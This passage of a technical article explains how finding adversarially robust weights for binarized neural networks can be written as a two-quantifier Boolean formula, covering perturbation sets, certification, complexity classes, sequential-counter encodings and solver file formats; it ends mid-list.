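# Finding robust neural network weights as a two-quantifier Boolean formula (2QBF)

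## Robustness, Boolean formulas and quantifiers

A two-quantifier Boolean formula, or 2QBF, is a statement that some setting of one group of true-or-false variables makes a condition hold for every setting of a second group. Programs that decide quantified formulas are used in planning and in checking circuits. Neural networks that classify images often fail when someone alters an image very slightly, and an engineer would like to find weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes, for which no such alteration causes a failure. If the first group of variables encodes the weights and the second encodes the alteration, the 2QBF is true exactly when such weights exist. A program that decides the formula would either produce the weights or prove that no network of that shape has them.

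### Networks and activations

A feedforward neural network computes its output layer by layer. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function, the activation. In the notation of *SART* (2026), a paper on checking networks by optimization, layer ℓ computes

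z⁽ℓ⁾ = W⁽ℓ⁾a⁽ℓ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ℓ⁾, a⁽ℓ⁾ = activation(z⁽ℓ⁾),

where W⁽ℓ⁾ is the table of weights, b⁽ℓ⁾ the list of biases and a⁽⁰⁾ the input. The last layer has no activation. In a classifier it produces one number per label, and the label with the largest number is the network's answer. Training changes the weights and biases. The architecture, meaning the number of layers, their sizes and the activation, stays as the designer chose it. From here on W stands for all the weights and biases together, and f(W, x) for the label that the network gives to input x.

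The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is an activation function that replaces negative sums with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example network max(0, 2x + 1), which maps the input 1 to 3 and the input −1 to 0. The sign activation function returns +1 if z is zero or more and −1 otherwise, so its output fits in a single bit.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation set

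In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found such changes by searching for those that most increased the network's error. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the image. Inputs changed in this way are called adversarial examples.

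Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation of why adversarial examples exist. Suppose a neuron has n inputs and weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the neuron's weighted sum by εmn. Each input changes only slightly, but the total grows with the number of inputs, and images have many. Their one-step attack changed each pixel by at most 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised the error rate of a simple classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%. Models are still vulnerable after more than a decade of work on defences. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, misled current commercial vision-language models with basic, long-known techniques.

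No useful classifier can withstand unlimited changes to its input, since an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. A claim of robustness must therefore limit the changes an attacker can make. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) does this by giving each example a set Δ of allowed changes. The perturbation set of an example x consists of all inputs x + δ, where δ is in Δ.

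For images, the usual limit is on the L∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel. With a limit of ε, all pixels may change at once, each by up to ε in either direction. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this choice by noting that an 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller differences. For inputs made of bits, the natural limit is on the number of flipped bits, or Hamming distance. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026), for example, tests digit images by flipping some of their pixels, each of which is −1 or +1.

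These sets differ enormously in size. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If each pixel is one bit and the attacker may flip at most three, the perturbation set has 80,315,705 members, and a computer can try them all. If each pixel has 256 levels and may move by one level in either direction, the set has up to 3⁷⁸⁴ members, about 10³⁷⁴. That is too many to test one by one, so a guarantee has to come from reasoning about the whole set.

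*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) defines a network as locally robust at an example x with correct label y if it gives y to every member of the perturbation set of x. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) requires only that the label stay the same as the network's own label for x, so a network can be robust at x even if it misclassifies x. A designer looking for good weights needs the stricter definition, which requires the correct label.

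### Boolean variables, SAT and quantifiers

A Boolean variable is either true or false, and Boolean formulas combine variables with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause is an "or" of literals, and a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an "and" of clauses. One of Albarghouthi's examples is (p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ r), which is true when p is true, q is false and r is true. No setting of the variables makes (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬q true.

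SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some setting of a formula's variables makes it true. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ settings, and SAT solvers avoid trying them all by working out what a partial setting forces and recording the causes of each dead end. They usually take their input in CNF. A SAT solver can also check whether a condition holds for every setting by searching for a setting that satisfies the condition's negation. Any such setting is a counterexample, and if none exists, the condition always holds.

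Quantifiers put both kinds of question into the formula itself. The formula ∃x φ ("there exists x such that φ") is true if at least one of the two values of x makes φ true, and ∀x φ ("for all x, φ") is true if both do. SAT is the case in which every variable has an ∃. Once the two quantifiers occur together, their order matters, as a two-variable formula in the lecture slides of Heule, *Reasoning with Quantified Boolean Formulas*, makes plain:

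φ = (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y).

This φ is true exactly when x and y have the same value. The formula ∀y ∃x φ is true because the choice of x may depend on y, so we can set x equal to y. But ∃x ∀y φ is false because a single x has to work for both values of y, and φ is false whenever y differs from x.

Logicians often describe this as a game, and Kauers and Seidl (2018) give the rules in *Symmetries of Quantified Boolean Formulas*. Two players set the variables in the order of their quantifiers. The existential player sets the ∃ variables and wins if the formula comes out true, while the universal player sets the ∀ variables and wins if it comes out false. The quantified formula is true exactly when the existential player has a winning strategy.

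In general, such a strategy is a tree with a branch for each possible move by the opponent. A 2QBF is simpler because it has only two blocks of variables, each with a single kind of quantifier. Either kind can come first, but for robustness the order is ∃ followed by ∀. The existential player sets the whole ∃ block, then the universal player sees those values and sets the whole ∀ block. Since the existential player moves only once, a winning strategy is a single setting of the ∃ block, called a witness.

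### Certification and robust weight synthesis

With a designer as the existential player and an attacker as the universal player, the game becomes a question about networks:

**∃W ∀δ ∈ Δ: f(W, x + δ) = y**

Robust weight synthesis is the problem of finding weights W such that, for every allowed change δ, the network with weights W gives the changed input x + δ the correct label y, or proving that no such weights exist. For an input made of bits, x + δ means x with some bits flipped. Marro and Lombardi write the problem almost identically, as a search for parameters under a "for all" constraint. They also link it to a common training method, which looks for weights that minimize the largest error an attacker can cause. That method has the same nesting, but with a numerical error in place of a true-or-false condition.

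The order of the quantifiers matters as much here as in the two-variable formula. The swapped sentence, ∀δ ∃W, would let the designer see the altered image before choosing the weights. It is true for almost any architecture, since for each single image some weights will usually produce the right label. That is no use to a designer who must release one network and then face every attack.

Certification is the problem of proving local robustness for a network whose weights are already fixed. Only one quantifier remains:

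∀δ ∈ Δ: f(W, x + δ) = y, with W known.

Narodytska and colleagues work on this certification problem and state that they study networks after training. A SAT solver can handle it by searching for a δ that produces a wrong label, but certification can only accept or reject the weights that training produced. *Efficient and Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Methods for Training Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same distinction in the context of training. Adding attacked images to the training data gives no guarantee for the whole perturbation set, so the paper makes robustness a constraint on the weights.

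A single neuron illustrates the difference. Suppose it has no bias, its three inputs and three weights are each −1 or +1, and its output is sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃). Suppose also that the input x = (1, 1, 1) has correct label +1 and the attacker can flip one entry of x. With weights (1, 1, −1), the sum is 1 and the output is correct, but flipping x₁ lowers the sum to −1, so certification fails. With weights (1, 1, 1), the sum is 3 and any one flip lowers it only to 1, so certification succeeds. The ∃∀ sentence is therefore true, with the weights (1, 1, 1) as a witness.

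If the attacker can make two flips, the weights (1, 1, 1) fail because the sum drops from 3 to −1. Three other settings start with a sum of 1, which the attacker can lower to −3. The remaining four give the wrong label before any attack. All eight settings fail, so the sentence is false, and no further training could make this neuron withstand two flips.

Complexity theory sorts these problems by what it takes to check an answer:

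- NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly.
- coNP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly.
- Σ₂ᴾ is the class of problems of the form "there exists a short u such that, for all short v, a condition that a computer can check quickly holds".

Finding an attack on a known network belongs to NP, since an altered image that fools the network is the proof. Certification belongs to coNP, because the same image proves that the answer is "no". Robust weight synthesis has the form of a Σ₂ᴾ problem, with the weights as u and the attacker's change as v. The proposed weights alone are not a proof that is quick to check, because checking that they are robust is a certification problem.

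### Binarized networks

Boolean methods start with binarized neural networks (BNNs), whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to train them, mainly to save memory and power. Training keeps a real-valued copy of each weight so that many small corrections can add up, but the network computes only with the signs, and the finished network needs only those. The slope of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, so training can't use it directly and substitutes an artificial slope. The finished network is still not entirely binary, because the input image has 8-bit pixels and a rescaling step between the sum and the sign function uses real constants.

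BNNs suit logical analysis because a one-bit weight is already a Boolean variable. The product of two values from {−1, +1} is +1 exactly when they agree, so a neuron's sum is determined by the number of agreements, and the sign function compares that number with a threshold. The three-input neuron above outputs +1 when at least two of its inputs agree with their weights. Narodytska and colleagues used this structure to build what they describe as the first exact Boolean representation of a deep network, for weights that training had already fixed. Exactness matters for a proof, and Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* that BNNs avoid floating-point arithmetic and the rounding errors that can undermine a guarantee.

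An ordinary ReLU network on a computer also consists of bits. But a 32-bit weight needs 32 Boolean variables instead of one for a binary weight, and every multiplication has to be encoded as its own circuit. Albarghouthi remarks that such machine arithmetic is harder for solvers in practice than arithmetic on idealized real numbers.

Binarization lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the task. On MNIST, Courbariaux and colleagues reached an error rate of 0.96%, compared with 0.94% for a similar network without binarization. On CIFAR-100, which contains small colour photographs in 100 classes, *Layerwise Progressive Freezing* (2026) lists 71.1% accuracy for a standard 18-layer network at full precision and 53.8% for the best fully binarized version. With only the weights binarized, accuracy was 69.5%, so most of the loss came from the one-bit activations.

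## What the formula claims and what it leaves out

One example is a weak test, because a network that gives the same label to every input may pass it. A useful formula therefore covers a list of examples x₁, …, x_N with correct labels y₁, …, y_N:

**∃W ∀δ ∈ Δ: f(W, x₁ + δ) = y₁ ∧ … ∧ f(W, x_N + δ) = y_N**

A single set of weights has to work for every example in the list. The formula still has only two quantifiers, whether the attacker applies the same change to every example or a different one to each.

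### What each answer establishes

If the formula is true, its witness is a set of weights that is robust on every listed example. Anyone can check the witness by running certification once for each example, without trusting the solver that found it.

If the formula is false, no weights for this architecture are robust on the listed inputs. Neither training nor certifying a single network can show this. Training can end with a fragile network even when robust weights exist, and certification rejects only one setting of the weights at a time. Even an architecture with 100 one-bit weights has 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 10³⁰.

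Both answers depend on the list of examples, the perturbation set and the architecture. But weights that withstand any two flips also withstand any one, and weights that are robust on a whole list are robust on every part of it. So removing perturbations or examples can't turn "true" into "false", and adding them can't turn "false" into "true".

### Three verdicts for one neuron

For the three-input neuron with output sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃), whether the formula is true depends on the list. In the cases below, the attacker may flip at most one input, and + and − stand for +1 and −1.

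**(a) (+,+,+) has label + and (−,−,−) has label −.** The formula is true, and (+,+,+) is the only one of the eight weight settings that is a witness. It gives sums of 3 and −3, which one flip can change only to 1 and −1, so the signs stay correct. A setting with a single − gives a sum of 1 on the input (+,+,+), and the attacker can lower that to −1. Settings with two or three − get (+,+,+) wrong even without an attack. The example (−,−,−) rules out no other settings, because reversing all the inputs of a neuron without a bias always reverses its output.

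**(b) Both inputs have label +.** The formula is false because the neuron always gives (+,+,+) and (−,−,−) opposite labels, even with no attacker. Yet a classifier that always outputs + would be correct on both inputs. Suppose the designer adds a free bias b, so that the output is sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b). With b = 3 the sum is never negative, so the neuron outputs + for every input. The formula is then true for all eight weight settings, even though the neuron has learned nothing about its inputs.

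**(c) (+,+,+) has label + and (+,−,−) has label −.** Without an attacker, the weights (+,+,+) and the weights (−,+,+) each classify both examples correctly. If the attacker can flip one input, the formula is false for this neuron and for every other classifier. The attacker can turn both examples into (+,+,−), by flipping the last input of (+,+,+) or the middle input of (+,−,−). A classifier gives (+,+,−) only one label, so it must misclassify one of the two examples after the attack.

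### Correct labels and constant classifiers

Case (b) with a bias shows why the list should contain examples with different labels. Case (a) shows why the network must give correct labels. If unchanged labels were enough, the weights (−,−,−) would count as robust there, although they give the wrong answer on both examples and all their altered versions. Marro and Lombardi note that a search based on unchanged labels usually also requires a minimum accuracy on unaltered inputs.

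*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a classifier "robust" if its labels stay the same when the input is perturbed, and "astute" if those labels are also correct.

### When the data make the formula false

Overlapping perturbation sets, as in case (c), are easy to detect before running a solver. If the attacker may flip up to k bits, the perturbation sets of two examples overlap exactly when the examples differ in at most 2k positions. One pair of examples with different labels and overlapping sets makes the formula false for every architecture.

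We can also calculate how much of the list any classifier could get right. For two labels, *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2021) pairs differently labelled examples whose perturbation sets overlap, using each example at most once. Any classifier makes at least one error on each pair, so the largest possible number of pairs is a lower bound on the errors. Case (c) has one pair, so no classifier can be robust and correct on both examples. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends this approach to many labels. It links every group of examples whose perturbation sets share an input and computes the lowest achievable error by linear programming. Combining the bounds for pairs of labels instead gives a much looser result.

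Overlap is rare in standard image collections. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest L∞ distance between training images with different labels. Perturbation sets of radius ε around such images can overlap only if this distance is at most 2ε. The distance was 0.737 in MNIST, where experiments typically use ε = 0.1. It was 0.212 in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the typical ε is 0.031.

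The formula must hold for every training image, so a few bad labels can make it false for a whole dataset. SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, contains a duplicate image with more than one label, which makes the formula for the full training set false for every architecture, even if the attacker can't change the images. After Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 images (the duplicates and one very noisy picture), the smallest distance between images with different labels was 0.094, which is above 2ε.

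### When the architecture makes the formula false

If no two examples with different labels have overlapping perturbation sets, some classifier is robust on the whole list. For d-bit inputs and two labels, a binarized network with one hidden layer and unrestricted integer biases is enough. It has one hidden neuron for each example labelled +, with weights equal to that example. On an input that differs from the example in h positions, the neuron's weighted sum is d − 2h. With a bias of 2k − d, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when h is at most k, that is, when the input lies in the example's perturbation set. The output neuron outputs + if any hidden neuron outputs +1. This network is robust on every listed example, so when differently labelled sets don't overlap, a result of "false" is due to the chosen architecture, as in case (b).

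An architecture can be too narrow for any choice of weights to be robust. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, study the same ∃∀ question for ReLU networks with real weights, under the name "robust memorization". They measure the attacker's radius as a fraction ρ of half the smallest distance between differently labelled examples, so perturbation sets overlap once ρ exceeds 1. For Euclidean distance, they construct a dataset of N examples with d inputs each on which a robust network needs at least ρ² · min(N − 1, d) neurons in its first hidden layer. With 784 inputs, at least 785 examples and ρ = 0.5, that is 196 neurons. For L∞ distance and any ρ between 0.5 and 1, some datasets require at least min(N − 1, d) neurons in that layer, which is 784 in this example. On these datasets, the formula is false for any network with a narrower first layer, no matter how many layers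 follow.

By comparison, robustness against very small changes requires almost no extra parameters. Kim and colleagues show that when ρ is below 1/(5N√d), about √N parameters are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about as many as it takes to fit N examples with no attacker.

### Robustness on new examples

The network with one hidden neuron per example also shows that a witness may perform poorly on inputs outside the list. It outputs − for everything outside the perturbation sets of its + examples, so a new image that should get + but differs from all of those examples in more than k pixels is mislabeled even without an attack. Similarly, the witness (+,+,+) in case (a) is robust at the two listed inputs, but a single flip can change its output at each of the other six possible inputs.

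A long enough list of examples gives a guarantee, because a binarized architecture has finitely many weight settings. Suppose the examples are independent random draws from the same source as future ones. Call a weight setting bad if an attacker could fool it on more than 5% of new examples. A bad setting is robust on all N listed examples with probability below 0.95ᴺ. With P one-bit weights there are at most 2ᴾ bad settings, so the probability that any of them passes is below 2ᴾ × 0.95ᴺ. For P = 1,000, this bound falls below 1% at about 13,600 examples. With at least that many, an attacker could very probably fool any weight setting the solver returns on no more than 5% of new examples. With only ten examples, the bound is greater than 1, so it gives no guarantee.

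Without a limit on the number of weight settings, even an unlimited supply of examples may not be enough. In ordinary learning, a classifier that fits enough examples will also do well on new ones if its class has a finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that this does not hold for robustness. They built a class with VC dimension 1 for which every method of choosing a member can fail, even when some member is perfectly robust. The classifiers give isolated wrong answers inside the perturbation sets of different examples, so one that is robust on every training example can still give wrong answers inside the perturbation sets of others.

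Bit flips are easier to handle because each perturbation set is finite. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) cites an earlier result that, when each set has at most m members, a single robust fit is enough but needs more examples, by a factor of about log m. For three flips in a 784-pixel image, the natural logarithm of m is about 18.

Two results from 2026 removed the need for extra examples by no longer requiring the learner to output a single network. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that robust learning needs no more examples in the worst case than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. If a class of VC dimension V contains a perfectly robust classifier, about V/α examples are enough to reduce the error under attack to α, whatever the perturbation sets are.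 Earlier bounds could grow exponentially with V. Montasser had proved the same rate for this case slightly earlier, in a different way.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's method finds robust weights for many random halves of the list and lets the resulting networks vote. To see why voting helps, suppose that an altered version of one example fools the vote of the networks fitted without that example. At least half of those networks must be wrong on the altered version, while every network fitted with the example is right on it by construction. A network's error on the altered version therefore shows that its half of the list lacked the example. A class of VC dimension V has too few distinct patterns of error to give this information about many examples at once. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that the vote can be fooled in this way on at most 60V examples, however long the list is.

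Each network in the vote requires a 2QBF solver to solve a separate ∃∀ problem, and the vote is larger than the architecture in the original formula. Montasser proved that some classes require a number of robust fits exponential in V, even with unlimited data. For networks with threshold activations, such as the sign function, his method needs only polynomially many. The rate is also a worst-case comparison, and Hanneke and Shaeiri point out that robust learning does need extra examples for some data distributions.

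More data cannot help if the architecture has no good weights. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) showed that a ReLU network with about N · d parameters can be robust on N well-separated training examples with d inputs each. But low error under attack on new examples can require exponentially many parameters in d, even when a flat boundary separates the two classes. The formula can therefore be true for every training list of a given size while no weights of that architecture are robust in general.

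Noisy labels add another difficulty. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) studies the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different label. Its result covers quantized networks and assumes that even the best network in the class makes some errors on new data. If a network has only about N parameters and its error on its N training examples is lower than the best network's error on new data, its average distance is at most of order 1/√d. A larger distance requires on the order of N · d parameters.

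### Sentences with other quantifiers

Several other questions about attacks use the same symbols in a different arrangement, and an answer to one does not settle another.

The swapped sentence, ∀δ ∃W, can be true when ∃W ∀δ is false. For example, no fixed weights let the three-input neuron classify (+,+,+), with label +, correctly under every choice of up to two flips. But for each altered input, weights equal to that input give a sum of 3 and the correct answer. Montasser describes the idea behind voting as a similar swap, in which most of the networks classify any given altered input correctly, although each network may fail on some other one. Voting is still a real defence because all the networks are fixed before the attack.

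**∃δ ∀x** means that one change works on every input to a network with known weights. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, uses this form to describe backdoors, where a small pattern forces the attacker's chosen label on any input that carries it. The witness is the pattern, so a true formula means the network is vulnerable. The neuron with weights (+,+,+) has such a pattern if the attacker can overwrite two inputs, because writing + in both makes the sum at least 1 whatever the third input is. The reverse order, ∀x ∃δ, means that every input has some change that fools the network. This is false for the same neuron if only one flip is allowed, since the input (+,+,+) withstands any single flip.

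**∀W ∀δ** expresses tolerance to faults in the stored weights, with W ranging over a small region around the trained values. Wurm lists bit-flip attacks on memory, radiation and imprecise analog hardware as causes of such faults. A witness for the ∃∀ formula gives no protection against these faults. In case (a), a fault in one weight turns the witness (+,+,+) into a setting that a single flip defeats.

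## Writing a binarized network with unknown weights as a 2QBF

To decide whether robust weights exist, a solver needs the condition f(W, x + δ) = y written as a formula over Boolean variables. Narodytska and colleagues built such a formula for certification, where the weights are constants. Most of their construction still works when the weights are unknown, but the neurons' thresholds and the variables for intermediate values need more care.

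### From real constants to a count

Batch normalization is the rescaling step between a neuron's sum and its sign function. It subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ, both measured on the training data, then multiplies by a learned number α and adds another, γ. A neuron with inputs x₁, …, xₙ, weights a₁, …, aₙ and bias b therefore outputs +1 when

α · (a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0.

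If α is positive, this is the same as a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≥ μ − b − σγ/α. The left side is an integer, so we can round the right side up to an integer C without changing the output. C then replaces the five real constants μ, b, σ, γ and α.

If A of the n inputs agree with their weights, the sum is A − (n − A) = 2A − n, so the neuron outputs +1 exactly when

**A ≥ D, where D = ⌈(n + C)/2⌉.**

When the weights are known, each agreement between an input and its weight is a literal. If "true" stands for +1, the literal for input j is xⱼ when the weight is +1 and ¬xⱼ when it is −1. The neuron then becomes the statement "the output is true exactly when at least D of these n literals are true".

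Narodytska and colleagues work through a neuron with two inputs, weights (+1, −1), b = −0.5, μ = −0.1, σ = 2, α = 0.12 and γ = 0.1. The right side of the inequality is about −1.27, which rounds up to C = −1, so D = 1. The neuron outputs +1 when at least one of x₁ and ¬x₂ is true, which is the single clause x₁ ∨ ¬x₂.

A negative α reverses the inequality, so "at least" becomes "at most" (Jia and Rinard, 2020, *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*). If α is zero, the output is constant and has the sign of γ.

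### Counting with clauses

The direct way to write "at least D of n literals are true" in CNF is to require a true literal in every group of n − D + 1. For n = 100 and D = 50 that takes about 10²⁹ clauses. A sequential counter avoids this by adding auxiliary variables, which name intermediate values. The variable r(i, j) means "at least j of the first i literals are true", and the counter computes it from the values for the first i − 1 literals:

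r(i, j) ↔ r(i−1, j) ∨ (lᵢ ∧ r(i−1, j−1)).

At least j of the first i literals are true exactly when at least j of the earlier ones are true, or at least j − 1 of them are true and lᵢ is too. Each equivalence takes at most four short clauses. The neuron's output is r(n, D). For three literals and D = 2, the counter is (l₁ ∧ l₂) ∨ (l₃ ∧ (l₁ ∨ l₂)), which is true when a majority of the three are true.

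A counter needs up to n · D auxiliary variables for one neuron. Jia and Rinard mention an alternative, the cardinality network, whose size grows only as n · log² D. A solver can also do without the clauses. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) extended the usual SAT file format with a line that represents a neuron directly. In their notation, `b 1 -2 3 0 2 4 0` means that x₄ is true exactly when at least two of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true.

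### The attack formula

Certification asks whether an attack exists, so its formula describes a successful one:

**Limit(δ) ∧ Network(x + δ, t) ∧ Wrong(t)**

The variables t are all the auxiliary variables, including the neuron outputs. For an input made of bits, δ consists of variables d₁, …, dₙ, and dᵢ is true when the attacker flips bit i. Because the original bit is a constant, the altered bit is either dᵢ or ¬dᵢ. Another counter limits the number of flips. The middle part is the conjunction of the encodings of all the neurons, where each neuron takes its literals from the previous layer.

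The last part of the formula encodes the condition that the network gives a wrong label. Narodytska and colleagues note that this doesn't require ranking all the labels, only checking that the correct one is not on top. They compare two labels by subtracting one score from the other. Inputs that both labels weight equally cancel, which again leaves a count to compare with a threshold. Ties need a rule, and the cautious choice is to treat them as errors.

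If the whole formula is unsatisfiable, the network is locally robust at x.

### Making the weights variables

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, independently developed an encoding at about the same time, starting from hardware design. Their neuron is a small circuit that compares each input with its weight, counts the agreements, and checks whether the count reaches half the number of inputs. One of their examples has the inputs (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) and the weights (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), where the first input is a constant that serves as the bias. Three positions agree, which meets the threshold of ⌈5/2⌉ = 3, so the neuron outputs 1.

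All the neuron circuits in a layer have the same structure and differ only in their weights and biases. To free the weights, we can connect that side of each circuit to variables instead of constants. The comparison of weight wⱼ with input xⱼ is then an agreement gate, which engineers call XNOR:

gⱼ ↔ (wⱼ ↔ xⱼ).

Four clauses make the gate g true exactly when w and x are equal: (¬g ∨ ¬w ∨ x), (¬g ∨ w ∨ ¬x), (g ∨ w ∨ x) and (g ∨ ¬w ∨ ¬x). The sequential counter is unchanged except that it counts the gates gⱼ instead of the literals xⱼ and ¬xⱼ.

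*Quantum Annealing Formulation for Binary Neural Networks* (2021) also treats binary weights as unknowns and gives the products of weights and inputs their own variables. It aims for exact training on a fixed dataset with no attacker, so the inputs to the first layer are constants and each product there is wⱼ or ¬wⱼ. If an attacker can change those inputs, they become variables, and the first layer needs gates like every other layer.

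Some shortcuts work only when the weights are known. Cheng and colleagues made their circuits smaller by finding neurons with the same weights on some of their inputs and counting those agreements only once. This is impossible when the weights are unknown, and so is the cancellation in the output layer. With n inputs to the output layer and no biases, the correct label y beats label i when y has more agreements than i. This is equivalent to at least n + 1 of 2n literals being true, where the literals are the n agreement gates of y and the negations of the n agreement gates of i.

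When the weights are unknown, it also matters whether "false" represents −1 or 0. Jia and Rinard use activations of 0 and 1, which makes it easier to pad the edges of an image with zeros. Their threshold includes the number of negative weights, which is constant only if the weights are known. With activations of −1 and +1, the threshold D = ⌈(n + C)/2⌉ does not depend on the weights.

### Thresholds without training

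D still depends on C, which depends on the normalization constants. The mean μ and the standard deviation σ are taken over the neuron's sums on the training data, so they can't be calculated until the weights are known. The designer can fix the thresholds in advance or make them unknowns, like the weights.

Cheng and colleagues' rule of one half is a fixed threshold. It leaves each neuron with a single bias bit, the weight of the constant input, and that bit can be a variable like any other weight.

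A free threshold lets the neuron compute every function it could compute with batch normalization. The constants affect the output only through D, and only values of D from 0 (always +1) to n + 1 (always −1) need to be considered. We can add n + 1 free bits u₁, …, uₙ₊₁ to the n agreement gates and require at least n + 1 true literals in total. If k of the free bits are true, at least n + 1 − k of the agreement gates must be true, so the choice of k sets the threshold. A negative α needs no extra variable, because reversing all the weights of a neuron changes A agreements into n − A and so turns "at most" into "at least". The free bits belong in the ∃ block with the weights, because otherwise the attacker could reset the network's thresholds after seeing the weights.

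Normalization causes a different problem in the output layer. If each label's score has its own real-valued scale, two scores can no longer be compared just by counting. Jia and Rinard therefore use one scale for all labels. This restriction did not reduce accuracy on a small CIFAR-10 network, which reached 55.22% with the shared scale and 54.74% with separate ones.

### The three-input neuron in full

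The neuron from the earlier sections shows the result on a small scale. Its input is (+,+,+), the correct label is +, and the attacker may flip one input. Write p ⊕ q for "exactly one of p and q is true". The altered input i is ¬dᵢ, which agrees with wᵢ exactly when wᵢ ⊕ dᵢ is true. The formula is

**∃w₁w₂w₃ ∀d₁d₂d₃: AtMostOne(d₁, d₂, d₃) → Majority(w₁ ⊕ d₁, w₂ ⊕ d₂, w₃ ⊕ d₃)**

AtMostOne is the CNF (¬d₁ ∨ ¬d₂) ∧ (¬d₁ ∨ ¬d₃) ∧ (¬d₂ ∨ ¬d₃). It goes on the left of an implication arrow because it restricts the attacker. If it were joined with "and" instead, the attacker could make the formula false for any weights by flipping all three inputs, which violates the limit. Restrictions on the designer are joined to the formula with "and".

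Substituting the four permitted moves gives four conditions that involve only the weights: Majority(w₁, w₂, w₃), Majority(¬w₁, w₂, w₃), Majority(w₁, ¬w₂, w₃) and Majority(w₁, w₂, ¬w₃). Only the assignment with all three weights true satisfies all four, and it is the same witness as before.

### Where the auxiliary variables go

The formula above needs no auxiliary variables because the neuron is so small. A real network needs a great many, and every variable in a quantified formula must belong to some quantifier. Let Def stand for the equations of all the gates and counters, such as g₁ ↔ w₁ ⊕ d₁, and let Right stand for "if the attacker keeps to the limit, the label is correct". There are four ways to place the auxiliary variables t:

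| Formula | Result |
|---|---|
| ∃W,t ∀δ: Def ∧ Right | Always false, since t cannot change with δ |
| ∃W ∀δ,t: Def ∧ Right | Always false, since the attacker can set t to wrong values |
| ∃W ∀δ ∃t: Def ∧ Right | Correct, but with three blocks |
| ∃W ∀δ,t: Def → Right | Correct, with two blocks |

In the top row, a single value of g₁ would have to equal w₁ ⊕ d₁ for both values of d₁. In the second row, the attacker can pick a g₁ that violates its equation, without attacking the network.

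The usual conversion to CNF, the Tseitin transform, produces the third row. It joins the gate equations to the formula with "and" and puts the new variables in an innermost ∃ block. The prefix becomes ∃∀∃, and solving formulas with this prefix is in general a harder class of problem than solving those with ∃∀.

Here the extra block adds no difficulty in principle, because exactly one setting of t satisfies Def once W and δ have values. "Some t satisfies Def and Right" and "every t that satisfies Def also satisfies Right" are therefore equivalent, since both are true exactly when that setting satisfies Right. The auxiliary variables can then move into the ∀ block if Def becomes a premise. The attacker can now set t to wrong values, but this doesn't help it, because the premise becomes false and the implication true.

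Def → Right is the negation of Def ∧ ¬Right, and Def ∧ ¬Right is the attack formula with the weights freed. If φ′ is that attack formula in CNF, robust weight synthesis becomes

**∃W ∀δ,t: ¬φ′(W, δ, t)**

or in words, "some weights leave the attack formula without a solution". Janota and Marques-Silva, in *Abstraction-Based Algorithm for 2QBF*, designed a solver for formulas of exactly this kind.

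They also explain that the negation is needed because an ∃∀ prefix in front of a plain CNF gives only an NP problem. Any clause that contains a variable and its negation is always true, so we can remove it. The attacker wins by making one of the remaining clauses false, and can make all the ∀ literals in any one of them false. We can therefore delete the ∀ literals, which leaves an ordinary SAT problem over the weights.

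### Two file formats

The negation matters in practice because of the format that most solvers read. In QBFLIB's *QDIMACS standard* (2005), a file lists the quantifier blocks on lines that begin with "e" for ∃ or "a" for ∀, followed by clauses and nothing else. There is no way to write ¬φ′ in it directly. Two versions of the problem do fit:

- **∃W ∀δ ∃t**, with the gate equations as clauses. The answer "true" means that robust weights exist.
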